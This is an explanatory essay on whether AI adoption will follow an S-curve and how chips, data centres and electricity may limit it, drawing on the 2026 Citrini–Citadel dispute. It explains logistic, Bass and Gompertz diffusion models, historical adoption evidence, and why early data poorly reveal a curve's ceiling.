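# S-curve models of AI adoption and the limits set by chips, data centres and electricity

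## The claim that AI adoption will level off, and the terms it uses

New technologies have often spread along an S-curve. A few people or firms adopt the technology first, many more follow within a short time, and then growth slows because most of those who want it already have it. Forecasters now apply the same curve to artificial intelligence (AI), partly to judge how soon it might change jobs and companies. But each use of AI takes up time on specialised chips, most of which are in data centres, large buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity. A shortage of chips, data centres or electricity may therefore slow the spread of AI even if more people want to use it.

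Both ideas figured in a dispute between two financial firms in February 2026.

### The scenario

Citrini Research, a small investment research firm led by James van Geelen, published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* on Substack on 22 February 2026. Most readers know the essay by its headline, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". Van Geelen developed it from an idea by the investor Alap Shah. It is written as a memo from June 2028, in which US unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak.

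In the story, the cause is that AI agents have become good at office work. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. Firms cut staff, keep up their output and spend part of the savings on more AI, which makes the next round of cuts possible. The people who lose their jobs spend less, so companies that sell to consumers sell less and cut costs in the same way. Citrini Research called this a loop with "no natural brake".

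On Monday 23 February 2026, the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones index 1.7%, though WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 2/23/2026* (2026) attributed the falls to new tariffs as well as fears about AI. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this was the first market dip that a self-published work of fiction had helped to cause. The firm had labelled the piece "a scenario, not a prediction". In a podcast interview later that week, transcribed in StationLM's *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), van Geelen gave the scenario a probability of 10 or 15%. Shah sketched a milder near future in Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026), in which firms might cut 5% of white-collar workers within 18 months.

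The plot includes an explanation of why AI might spread faster than earlier technologies did, which deserves fair consideration. Much of the plot, though, concerns mortgages, private lending and card fees, which have little to do with how technologies spread.

In the story, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million. It can therefore buy more AI without new capital or optimism about the future. The price of its AI could rise by 75% before the $15 million saving was gone.

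In Citrini Research's scenario, competition drives the firms most threatened by AI to adopt it fastest, because their share prices have already collapsed and their boards want action. In the past, established firms have often resisted a new technology and lost ground slowly, as Kodak did. Van Geelen estimated in the interview that the cost of having AI do a given mental task had fallen by a factor of 10 to 30 in a year, so a task too expensive to automate in one quarter might be worth automating two quarters later. The scenario also has smaller models running on phones and laptops, which reduces the load on data centres.

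The scenario is weaker on supply because it treats shortages only as good news for the suppliers' shareholders. In its version of 2028, GE Vernova has no turbine capacity left to sell until 2040 and the chipmaker TSMC runs its factories at over 95% of capacity, yet nobody fails to get the computing they want.

### Flight's reply

Frank Flight of Citadel Securities answered the essay two days after it came out, in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026). The paper begins with the state of the US economy at the time, with unemployment at 4.28%, job advertisements for software engineers up 11% on the year, and investment in AI running at about $650 billion, or 2% of GDP. Its argument about adoption has seven steps. The word in brackets after each step shows whether it is a claim about forecasting, demand (how much AI people and firms want to use) or supply (how much computing there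 is to run it on).

1. AI can displace office workers quickly only if it spreads through workplaces quickly, so a forecast of mass displacement depends on a forecast of diffusion. (Forecasting)
2. If displacement were close, the share of people who use AI for work every day should be turning upwards. In the survey data that Flight charted, it looks "unexpectedly stable". (Demand)
3. Technologies have historically spread along an S-curve. Early use is slow and expensive. Growth picks up as costs fall and supporting infrastructure develops, and it slows once the next adopter has less to gain than the last. Regulation and the cost of reorganising a business also help to flatten the curve. (Demand)
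4. Markets often take the steep stretch of the curve and extend it in a straight line, and so they expect too much. (Forecasting)
5. Replacing office work would take "orders of magnitude more compute" than the world now uses. Compute is the capacity of chips to carry out calculations, and it needs factories, data centres and energy behind it. (Supply)
6. Rapid automation would therefore push up the price of compute. Wherever compute came to cost more than a person for the same task, the firm would keep the person. (Supply, acting on demand through price)
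7. AI that can speed up its own improvement will not necessarily speed up its own spread. In Flight's words, "Recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption." (Forecasting)

The claims about demand are independent of the claims about supply. Adoption could level off because no more people want to use AI, even if chips are idle, or because people who want to use it are waiting for chips that have not been made yet. The two situations might look the same on an adoption chart for a while, but they would call for different forecasts, because new factories and power stations can fix a shortage of supply but not a lack of demand.

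Flight did not say at what level or when adoption would flatten. Flight concluded that AI could cause a lasting fall in demand across the economy only if five conditions held at the same time: adoption accelerated markedly, compute grew without constraint, AI replaced nearly all labour, governments did nothing in response, and new investment absorbed very little of the gains.

*Infl-AI-tion Risks* (Flight, 2026) made the supply claim on 17 February, a week before the dispute. It argued that each further gain in what AI can do takes disproportionately more compute, so progress would come to depend on chips and power, which do not multiply by themselves as software can. It made an exception for breakthroughs that reduce the need for compute. In April, *The Economics of Intelligence* (Flight, 2026) named scarce compute and power, ahead of the models' ability, as the limit on AI. By June the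 emphasis had shifted to who could pay. *Tokenomics* (Flight, 2026) expected "uneven diffusion", in which a narrow group of firms with enough money and hard enough problems would use the most demanding AI, while the rest of the economy used simpler models until the physical constraints eased.

These views come from Citadel Securities, a market maker, which earns its money by standing ready to buy and sell securities. The firm states at the end of the February essay that the text is not investment research. Flight offered charts and reasoning but did not fit a curve or test the S-curve against another shape. The essay therefore has only the authority of an argument, although Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reported it in Fortune as a settled victory. The other side has interests too. Citrini Research writes for investors, and Shah runs a fund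 that bets both for and against shares and once worked at Citadel, the hedge fund with the same founder as Citadel Securities, according to Hidden Forces' *Why History Can’t Prepare Us for What’s Coming*.

### Adoption and intensity of use

In the podcast interview, van Geelen conceded that Flight's line about recursive adoption was "extremely true". He thought the best rebuttal had come from the investor Gavin Baker, who pointed out that the world is short of watts and wafers (electricity, and the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips). Van Geelen replied that the change would come even if it took five or seven years. His main objection was that the S-curve is "describing the wrong variable", because it tracks how many people use AI rather than how much they use it and what it can do for them.

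His example was the spellchecker. It arrived as a feature of word processors that people already had, so there was no separate adoption to count. If agents arrive in the same way, inside programs that everyone already uses, a chart of new users could stay flat while the amount of work AI does grows quickly.

Adoption is the share of people or firms that use a technology at all, and intensity of use is how much each adopter uses it. For language models, a convenient measure of intensity is the number of tokens used. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, roughly a short word or part of one. Total use is the number of users multiplied by their average use. Diffusion is the spread of a technology in both adoption and intensity.

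Take an invented company with 1,000 employees, in which adoption follows an S-curve and each user's consumption doubles every year:

| Year | Users | Tokens per user per day | Total tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 2 | 400 | 20,000 | 8 million |
| 3 | 700 | 40,000 | 28 million |
| 4 | 780 | 80,000 | 62.4 million |
| 5 | 800 | 160,000 | 128 million |

Between the fourth and fifth years, the number of users grows by less than 3%, so by that measure AI has nearly finished spreading through the company. But total use more than doubles in the same year, and whoever supplies the computing has to provide for all of it.

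A shortage of computing limits total use. It reduces the number of users only if the supplier turns some of them away or raises the price until they leave. In the same example, if the company could obtain no more than 60 million tokens a day, all 800 people could still be users in the fifth year, with 75,000 tokens each per day.

Flight saw the distinction and wrote that how intensively people use AI at work matters more than whether they use it. The February essay measured how often people use AI, which captures part of that intensity. But a count of daily users treats an employee who asks a chatbot one question each morning the same as one who keeps several agents running all day.

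Spending figures come closer to measuring intensity, and six months later *Elastic Expectations* (Flight, 2026) showed how much it can change. The paper used payment records from the company Ramp, covering more than 70,000 firms. In July 2026, AI spending per employee rose 49% in a single month among the top 1% of firms, compared with 9% for the median firm. The average price of a token, weighted by usage, fell 40% between the end of June and mid-August, perhaps partly because users moved to cheaper models. The top 1% are the firms that spend most per employee, so they may differ from month to month. Still, these firms already used AI heavily, so a survey of adoption would have recorded no change.

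### Training, inference and agents

Companies use AI compute for training and inference. In training, computers process enormous amounts of text and other data to make a model, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. The cost of a training run does not depend on how many people later use the model, while the cost of inference grows with every request. Both can use the same kinds of chips, so a company that is short of them may have to choose between training its next model and serving its current customers.

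Adoption and intensity mainly affect inference, when a model produces its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the model has to take account of the text it is working with, called its context. In a short exchange with a chatbot, the context may be a question and a few paragraphs. An agent's context keeps growing, and may hold the original instructions, the files it has opened, the results of its earlier steps and the mistakes it has had to undo. Flight argued in April that longer contexts and longer chains of steps raise the compute for each task, often more than proportionally.

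This is why one person's use of AI can multiply in a way that telephone use, which is limited by the hours a person can talk each day, cannot. In the fictional Citrini scenario, the median American consumes 400,000 tokens a day by March 2027, ten times as many as at the end of 2026, largely because agents work in the background without waiting for a request. Using actual trends, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity for inference.

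"Capability" differs from all of these terms. It means what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them to do it. Citrini Research's joke that professors kept fitting "a new sigmoid" (an S-shaped curve) to the data each year was about capability, while Flight's S-curve was about adoption. Capability could level off while adoption kept rising, or the reverse.

### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity at a given moment, and energy is the amount it uses over a period. A 2-kilowatt kettle that runs for three minutes uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours of energy. Data centres' power is usually measured in gigawatts (GW), or millions of kilowatts, and their energy use in terawatt-hours (TWh), or billions of kilowatt-hours. A large AI campus can draw about a gigawatt. If it did so for all 8,760 hours of a year, it would use 8.76 TWh.

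Forecasts of national electricity use usually give energy in terawatt-hours, while plans for data centres usually give power in gigawatts. The difference matters for any claim that electricity will limit AI, because a grid operator has to match supply to demand at every moment. A region can produce plenty of energy over the year and still lack the power to run one more data-centre campus on the hottest afternoon of the summer.

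## How S-curve models work

Flight's February essay relied on an S-curve but gave no equation. Several equations produce the shape, and they can give different forecasts from the same early data because they differ in how adoption starts and levels off. The simplest is the logistic curve. According to the teaching notes *Logistic Model*, the Belgian mathematician Pierre Verhulst developed it in 1838 for populations whose growth slows as they become crowded.

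### The logistic curve

Applied to adoption, the logistic equation is

dx/dt = r x (1 − x/K)

Here x is adoption, for example the percentage of firms that use AI, and t is time in years, so dx/dt is the speed of adoption in percentage points per year. K is the ceiling, and r is the proportional growth rate at the start, when hardly anyone has adopted. The bracket equals the share of eventual adopters who have not yet adopted, so it shrinks from almost 1 towards 0 as x approaches K.

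The speed of adoption therefore depends on the number of people who have adopted multiplied by the number who eventually will but haven't yet. Adoption is slow early on, when few people have adopted, and late, when few are left to adopt. It is fastest at the midpoint, when adoption has reached half its ceiling and the two groups are equal.

To find adoption at a given date, take the ratio of adopters to people still to come, x/(K − x). Under the logistic equation this ratio multiplies by the same factor, e^r, every year (e is about 2.718). At the midpoint, which happens at time m, the ratio is 1. At any other time it is e^(r(t − m)), and rearranging gives

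x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Suppose the ceiling is 80% of firms, r is 1 per year and the midpoint falls in year 5. In year 2, three years before the midpoint, adoption is 80 / (1 + e^3), or 80 / 21.1, which is about 4%. The other years work in the same way:

| Year | Adoption (%) | Speed (points per year) | Proportional growth (% per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 95 |
| 4 | 21.5 | 15.7 | 73 |
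| 5 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 50 |
| 6 | 58.5 | 15.7 | 27 |
| 7 | 70.5 | 8.4 | 12 |
| 8 | 76.2 | 3.6 | 5 |

Percentage growth falls from the first day, long before the speed of adoption peaks. By year 4, percentage growth has dropped to 73%, but nearly three quarters of the eventual adopters have still to adopt. A fall in percentage growth is therefore poor evidence that adoption is about to level off.

### The Bass and Gompertz curves

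If x is zero in the logistic equation, the speed is zero too, and nobody ever adopts. The forecaster has to assume some first users. Frank Bass, a marketing scholar at Purdue University, dealt with this in 1969 by adding a second reason to buy:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F, which equals x/K, is the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted. In each short period, some of the remaining people adopt independently at rate p, perhaps because they saw an advertisement. Others imitate existing adopters at rate qF, which rises as more people adopt. When p is zero, the equation becomes the logistic. The curve is S-shaped only when q is larger than p. If q is zero, for example, adoption is fastest at the start and slows from then on.

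Typical values for consumer goods are around 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. With those values, adoption reaches half its ceiling in about six and a half years. A logistic curve with the same q that starts from one eventual adopter in a thousand takes 18 years to reach that point, so even a small p greatly shortens the slow beginning. Bass (1969) tested the model on eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and timing of peak sales well, though on historical data. Mahajan, Muller and Bass (1995), in *Diffusion of New Products*, described the pattern as repeating across many products and countries.

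The Gompertz curve has a different kind of slowdown. Its equation is

dx/dt = r x ln(K/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Its speed peaks at K/e, about 37% of the ceiling, and a long, gradual approach to the ceiling follows. Take a Gompertz curve with the same 80% ceiling as the example above, and set it so that it also passes through 40% in year 5 at 20 points per year. In year 8 it still has 6 points to go, against 4 for the logistic.

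The gap between the logistic and Gompertz models is much larger when the ceiling is unknown. If adoption is fastest when 30% of firms have adopted, the ceiling is 60% under a logistic curve and about 82% under a Gompertz curve. Metcalfe (2005), in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, notes that many real curves are steepest before adoption reaches half its ceiling.

### Evidence from farms and factories

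The economist Zvi Griliches made the logistic curve a standard tool for studying new technology. In *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), he fitted logistic curves to the share of corn acreage in different parts of the United States planted with hybrid seed, which breeders produce by crossing selected strains. *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2020) reports that the data covered 132 districts in 31 states and that each curve accounted for more than 90% of the variation in its district. These close fits are less informative than the differences between districts, because many S-shaped equations would fit a series that rises once and then flattens.

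*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) described each area's adoption curve by its starting date, speed and ceiling. Parts of Iowa had 10% of their corn acreage in hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama did not reach 10% until after 1948. Adoption also rose from 10% to 90% faster in Iowa. By 1959 the ceiling was close to 100% in most of the Corn Belt, but only about 30 to 60% in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota. The South was heading for a ceiling of 70 to 80%.

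Profit explained much of this. Hybrids yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, so a field that had produced 50 bushels an acre gained 7.5 to 10 bushels, and one that had produced 20 gained only 3 to 4. Farmers switched faster where the gain was larger. Many farmers on poor western land never switched because they would have lost money on the seed.

For hybrid corn, supply largely determined when the curve began, and demand determined how steep and how high it was. A hybrid bred for Iowa would not necessarily grow well in Alabama, so seed companies and public research stations had to develop new strains for each region, and the companies went first to the largest markets. Southern farmers started late largely because nobody was selling them a good hybrid. Griliches found that seed was rarely the limiting factor after the first few years.

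Griliches measured acreage, which depends on both how many farmers used hybrid seed and how much each one planted. Almost no farmer planted a whole crop with hybrids on the first try, so a count of farmers who had tried the seed would have risen earlier than the acreage did.

Mansfield's *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961) extended the method to firms, using twelve innovations in coal mining, iron and steel, brewing and railways. Nearly all required heavy equipment. According to Stokey's summary, the time until half of the large firms had adopted an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8. Adoption was faster when the innovation was more profitable and slower when it cost more relative to the firm's assets. Other things equal, r was about 0.5 per year higher for an innovation that paid for itself twice as fast as firms in the industry required than for one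 that just met the requirement.

Mansfield's equation fitted these adoption speeds almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.997. But a close fit was likely, because the equation had six adjustable numbers for only twelve innovations. Every innovation in the sample eventually reached all the firms, so the study is evidence about how fast a technology spreads but not about the level at which adoption will stop.

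Firms could also take years to fully adopt a technology after they started using it. Metcalfe reports that Mansfield studied 30 railways that switched to diesel engines and found that more than 70% took over eight years to complete the change. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield later added that production bottlenecks can slow diffusion, as they did with the Boeing 707, and called diffusion models "reasonably helpful, if crude, devices".

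The best-known terms for the stages of adoption come from the sociologist Everett Rogers's book *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). Rogers sorted adopters by how early they act: innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (the next 13.5%), the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and laggards (16%). If adoption dates follow a bell curve, the running total is an S-curve. The percentages are defined as slices of that bell curve, not measured from data. They cover only people who eventually adopt, so a forecaster who says AI has reached "the early majority" is assuming a ceiling on the number of adopters.

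### Three causes of the same curve

Mansfield argued that farmers and railways didn't all adopt at once because information spreads slowly. Firms hear about an innovation from those that already use it. If users and non-users meet at random, the share of meetings that bring one of each together is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the share of users. If each such meeting has a fixed chance of producing a new user, adoption follows the logistic equation. Economists call this the contagion or epidemic model. It assumes that the innovation is worthwhile for everyone, so the only reason not to adopt it is not knowing about it.

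The economic historian Paul David doubted this. Farmers differed in acreage, credit and skill, and some who knew all about a new machine were right not to buy it. His example in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (2003) is the mechanical reaper, which replaced harvest workers in the American Midwest before the Civil War. A reaper cost the same regardless of farm size, so it paid only above a certain acreage of grain. Large farms bought first, and smaller ones followed once the machine had become cheaper relative to hired labour and its inventor, Cyrus McCormick, had improved the design.

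This threshold model can reproduce the logistic curve exactly. Suppose each potential buyer has a highest acceptable price, and M is the median of those prices. Suppose also that at a price c, the fraction of them willing to buy is

1 / (1 + (c/M)^g)

where g is larger the more alike the buyers are. Now let the price fall at a steady proportional rate s, and pass the median at time m. Then c/M equals e^(−s(t − m)), and the fraction who have bought is

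1 / (1 + e^(−gs(t − m)))

This is a logistic curve with r equal to g times s, even though every buyer has full information from the start. If the price halves every year, s is 0.69, and a g of 1.44 gives the r of 1 in the earlier example. The low end of van Geelen's estimate for AI is a tenfold price fall each year. With the same buyers, r would then be 3.3, and if price were the only obstacle, adoption would go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in 1.3 years instead of 4.4.

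The price of the alternative can affect adoption as much as the price of the new technology. Stokey describes work by Manuelli and Seshadri on American tractors, which went on sale in 1910. Tractor prices fell most sharply before 1920, but few farmers bought one in those years. Tractor use spread fastest after farm wages began to rise in the mid-1930s, because tractors save labour.

A third cause is that buyers are slow to make complementary investments, the other changes needed before the new technology pays off. The usual example is the electrification of factories. Horsepower figures compiled by Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*, show that electric motors made up about 5% of the power capacity of American manufacturing in 1899 and 25% in 1909. The share was just over 50% in 1919 and about 78% in 1929, 45 years after the first factory used an electric motor, according to Devine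 (1983).

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to the old factories, which still worked. A steam engine drove the machines through long overhead shafts and belts, which the buildings had to be strong enough to support. At first, many firms used an electric motor only to turn a section of the old shafting. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then put up light, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Few owners would demolish a working factory to do this, and many waited for the investment boom of the 1920s. In that decade, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by more than 5% a year, after about thirty years of growth below 1% a year.

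Cheaper power from central stations helped too, but David and Wright warn against attributing the delay to supply alone. Damron found in *Gains from factory electrification* that North Carolina manufacturers who did electrify in the early 1900s raised their productivity and output relative to those who did not.

Complementary investment does not always produce an S-curve. If firms rebuilt a constant share of their remaining old factories each year, adoption would be fastest at the start. A slow start must have another cause, such as expensive power or engineers not yet knowing the best layout.

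### Why the cause matters for a forecast

The shape of an S-curve does not show what caused it. David calls most of these models "observationally equivalent" at the level where economists usually work. In *Models of Technology Diffusion*, Geroski (1999) treats the slow spread of information and differences between firms as rival explanations of the same S-curve.

The three causes could produce identical adoption curves until conditions change, and very different ones afterwards. For example, the price might stop falling once adoption has reached 20%. If contagion was driving the curve, adoption keeps rising because users go on meeting non-users. If the falling price was driving it, adoption stops at 20% because everyone willing to pay that price has already bought. If firms were waiting to rebuild, adoption continues at the pace they rebuild.

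The US Department of Energy made a decision of this kind in 1980, according to *The Bass Model In Action*. It planned to introduce solar batteries widely and surveyed home builders to estimate p and q. The results suggested that early users would not be satisfied enough to recommend the product, so the department postponed the launch until the technology improved. The delay made sense if sales depended on recommendations, but a subsidy might have worked better if the obstacle was price.

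The speed of an S-curve can also mislead. David points out that the national curve for hybrid corn rises more slowly than the curves for many individual states, because the states began using it at different dates. An economist who reads speed as a sign of profit would then conclude that hybrid corn was less profitable for the nation than for those states. The same could happen with AI, since software firms and building firms started using it at different times. Adoption could be very fast within each industry but look gradual across all firms together.

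Flight expects an S-curve mostly for threshold and complementary-investment reasons, so the forecast depends on future prices and on how much firms have to reorganise to use AI. Van Geelen's spellchecker example implies that they may have to reorganise very little. In *Computer And Dynamo* (1989), David compared computers to electric power to explain why productivity was growing so slowly despite rapid innovation. Whether the comparison extends to AI agents depends on how many firms have to reorganise before agents save them money.

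### When the ceiling moves

All the equations so far have a fixed K. Griliches wrote that the ceiling for hybrid corn would change with better hybrids, better markets for corn or large changes in acreage, but a constant ceiling still fitted nearly all the districts well. AI is a harder case because this year's product may do things that last year's could not.

One way to allow for this is to add logistic curves together, one for each generation of the product. *Bi-logistic growth* (Meyer, 1994) sets out a version with two phases, which may overlap or follow one another. Suppose that chatbots appeal to 30% of firms, with a midpoint in year 4, and that agents later bring in another 50%, with a midpoint in year 10. If r is 1 for both, total adoption is about 15% in year 4, 27% in year 6 and 31% in year 7, when it seems to be levelling off. It then rises to 55% in year 10 and 74% in year 12.

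The other way is to make the ceiling K a function of time, which gives dx/dt = r x (1 − x/K(t)). In *Carrying capacity*, Meyer and Ausubel (1999) let the ceiling rise along an S-curve as new technologies lift the limit on a population. They applied the model to the historical populations of England and Japan, and one change of limit appeared to be enough for each. *The logistic population model with slowly varying carrying capacity* (Shepherd and Stojkov, 2007) notes that such equations seldom have an exact solution. Forecasters therefore usually calculate the path step by step.

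If the ceiling rises by a steady percentage each year, growth continues indefinitely. With r at 1 and a ceiling that grows 10% a year, x settles at 90% of the ceiling and then also grows 10% a year. Adoption cannot do this for long because it is a share and cannot exceed 100%, but tokens per user have no such limit. A moving ceiling therefore matters far more for intensity of use, and for the demand for computing, than for the number of adopters.

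The trouble with a movable ceiling is that it can fit almost anything. Write G for the proportional growth rate at a given moment and rearrange the equation:

K(t) = x / (1 − G/r)

This formula produces a ceiling for any rising path whose growth rate stays below r. For exponential growth of 50% a year, with r at 1, the ceiling is always twice the current level. A curve that never levels off would therefore count as a logistic, and no data could prove the model wrong. Adding logistic curves together leads to the same problem, because each new curve brings three more adjustable parameters.

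Knudson (1991), in *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models*, found that a model with a flexible ceiling fitted the spread of semi-dwarf wheat in the United States better than one with a fixed ceiling. Some improvement was to be expected from the extra freedom, so the better fit is only weak support for the flexible ceiling. In a recent application to AI, Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, models a firm's progress as three successive logistic waves under a ceiling that rises with the abilities of AI models. Barr, a consultant, scored some inputs personally and assumed others, including a third wave 30% less steep than the second. Barr compares the scores with later profit margins at only ten firms, so the paper illustrates the method but does little to test it.

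The objection is much weaker if the forecaster ties the ceiling to something measured separately. Griliches set the ceilings for corn by hand, which gave him some room to adjust them, but he then showed that yields and farm sizes accounted for much of the variation between them. An AI forecaster could do the equivalent by using costs and tasks to estimate which firms stand to gain, then publishing the resulting ceiling before the adoption figures arrive. Flight's S-curve has no ceiling or date, so it is compatible with almost any adoption figures over the next few years.

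## Why early data cannot show where the curve will level off

Flight left out the ceiling, the level where adoption flattens. Fitting a curve to the adoption figures collected so far rarely reveals it when a technology is in its early years. Even if adoption follows a perfect logistic curve, figures from well before the midpoint contain almost no information about the ceiling.

### Two curves that look the same

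While x is small compared with K, the bracket (1 − x/K) in the logistic equation is close to 1 and adoption grows almost exponentially. The formula for adoption then reduces to

x(t) ≈ K e^(−rm) e^(rt)

We can use early data to estimate the growth rate r and the product K e^(−rm), which sets the curve's early height. We cannot use them to estimate the ceiling K and the midpoint m separately, because a curve with a ceiling three times as high and a midpoint (ln 3)/r years later follows nearly the same early path. If r is 1 per year, that delay is 1.1 years.

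Two curves both have r = 1. The first has a ceiling of 30% and a midpoint in year 5, and the second has a ceiling of 90% and a midpoint in year 6.1.

| Year | Adoption, ceiling 30% | Adoption, ceiling 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| 6 | 21.9 | 42.8 |
| 8 | 28.6 | 78.3 |

In year 3 the curves are 0.3 percentage points apart. A random survey of 1,000 firms would have a margin of error of about 1.2 points, and reducing that margin to the size of the gap would require surveying roughly 15,000 firms.

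In principle, three exact readings at equal intervals are enough to calculate K. But if the readings for years 1 to 3 are rounded to one decimal place, as in the table, the calculation gives a ceiling of 19% for the first curve and 14% for the second. Both estimates are far too low, and the curve with the higher ceiling gets the lower estimate.

All of this assumes that the curve is a logistic, which a forecaster cannot know in advance. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Before that point, a forecaster could not distinguish one ceiling from another, even with unlimited perfect data. Real adoption could behave similarly. Early figures come entirely from the people Rogers called innovators and early adopters, and if later groups decide differently, the early figures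 contain no information about those groups. A forecaster who picks the logistic because it has only three numbers to estimate will get a ceiling, but with what Sandberg and colleagues call "spurious certainty".

### Reading the ceiling from falling growth

The usual remedy relies on the way a logistic slows down. Dividing the logistic equation by x gives the proportional growth rate:

G = r − (r/K) x

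On a graph of growth against adoption, this is a straight line that starts at r and reaches zero when x equals K. The forecaster proceeds as follows:

1. Work out the proportional growth between each reading and the next.
2. Plot each growth rate against the level of adoption at the time.
3. Draw the straight line that fits the points best.
4. Extend the line until growth reaches zero, and read off the adoption level there as the ceiling.

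On the 30% curve above, growth is 96.7% a year when adoption is 1% and 86.7% a year when adoption is 4%. Growth falls by 10 percentage points for every 3 percentage points of adoption, so it reaches zero at 30% adoption, where the curve levels off.

The data cover only a short piece of the line, and the forecaster has to extend it a long way to estimate the ceiling. If the second growth rate came out 5 points too high, the estimated ceiling would be 59%. If it came out 5 points too low, the estimate would be 20%. If it came out 10 points too high, the line would be flat and there would be no ceiling. An error of 0.2 of a percentage point in a single survey reading near 4% is enough to shift the growth rate by 5 points.

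A temporary slowdown causes a similar error. Suppose adoption is on the 90% curve and has reached 10%, where growth should be 89% a year. Many firms then freeze their budgets for a year, and growth drops by a quarter to 67%. A line through that point and the earlier one at 4% adoption reaches zero growth at 24% adoption. The forecaster would conclude that adoption was nearly halfway to its ceiling when it was only a ninth of the way there.

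### How large the errors are

Researchers can measure these errors by generating artificial data from a curve with a known ceiling and fitting only the early part. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) reports about 35,000 such fits, which Modis and Alain Debecker ran with many combinations of noise and record length. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half the range of the S-curve and each reading is accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling will be less than 20%, with 90% confidence. A fitted ceiling of 60% would then suggest a true ceiling of roughly 50 to 75%.

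That result is fairly encouraging, but data that cover half the range have already reached the midpoint. The condition is also circular, because checking whether the data cover half the range requires knowing the ceiling.

After some 15,000 to 20,000 further fits to real data, Modis (2007) warned in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* that all fitting programs tend to produce ceilings that are too low, and that noisy data make this worse. Modis usually repeated each fit with different weights on the data and kept the highest ceiling. Even so, a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

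The errors are much larger when the data stop earlier. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, ran 10,000 simulations for each of many stopping points. Each simulation had 50 yearly readings with noise of about 10% in the early ones. Wagenvoort compared two ways of fitting. The first looks for the ceiling that makes ln(x/(K − x)) closest to a straight line over time, which it would be on a true logistic. The second fits the curve directly to the adoption figures. When the data stopped at 5% of the true ceiling, the results were:

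| Method | Median fitted ceiling, as a multiple of the true one | Middle half of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.55 |
| Direct fit | 0.7 | 0.2 to 20 |

The straight-line method consistently underestimates the level at which the curve flattens, while the direct fit can give almost any answer. This underestimation lasted until the data covered 30 to 40% of the curve, and it also appeared with Gompertz curves and other kinds of noise. The straight-line estimates of the growth rate were roughly right throughout.

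When researchers fit the Bass model to data on real products, the estimated ceiling often lies close to the number of adopters in the last period observed. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) refitted the model to twelve innovations as later observations came in. Across the twelve, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5% for each 10% rise in the observed number of adopters. If that ratio held while adoption doubled, a ceiling first estimated at 30% would rise to about 43%.

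Van den Bulte and Lilien found that estimates moved by about the same amount in simulated data, where the true ceiling was fixed and the model was correct, so a moving estimate does not necessarily mean that the market itself was growing. In conditions typical of marketing, the fitted ceiling could be 20% too low and the imitation rate q 30% too high. When they tried more flexible models with extra parameters on six of the innovations, the estimates moved even more. A later study, *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that estimates could move in opposite directions depending on how lopsided the true curve was.

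Citrini Research jokes about professors who fit a new sigmoid every year, and Sandberg and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a simulated epidemic by refitting a logistic curve as the data accumulated. Until the true midpoint arrived, the fitted midpoint stayed close to the date of the forecast. A logistic curve's ceiling is exactly twice its level at the midpoint, so a fitted ceiling near twice the latest reading should make a forecaster suspicious.

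In July 2020, a peer-reviewed paper predicted that COVID-19 infections would peak that October and total 14.12 million worldwide. By September 2021, there had been at least ten times that many cases.

Better software cannot fully solve this problem. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (2020) proves that, under common conditions, forecasters cannot reliably estimate key parameters of the Bass model until more than two thirds of the time to the peak in new adoptions has passed. With parameter values typical of consumer goods, that point comes after about four years, when a quarter of the eventual adopters have already bought. The proof covers only unbiased estimates based solely on adoption data, so methods that use other information might give reliable estimates sooner.

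### Logistic fits to AI data

*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) is one of the few published papers that fit logistic curves to AI adoption. It estimates how exposed 236 occupations are to AI agents in five American metropolitan regions. The estimates depend on how fast employers in each region adopt agents, which the paper models with a logistic curve. To check whether the chosen growth rates were plausible, Gupta and Kumar fitted logistic curves to two sets of data. They use k for the growth rate, which is written r here.

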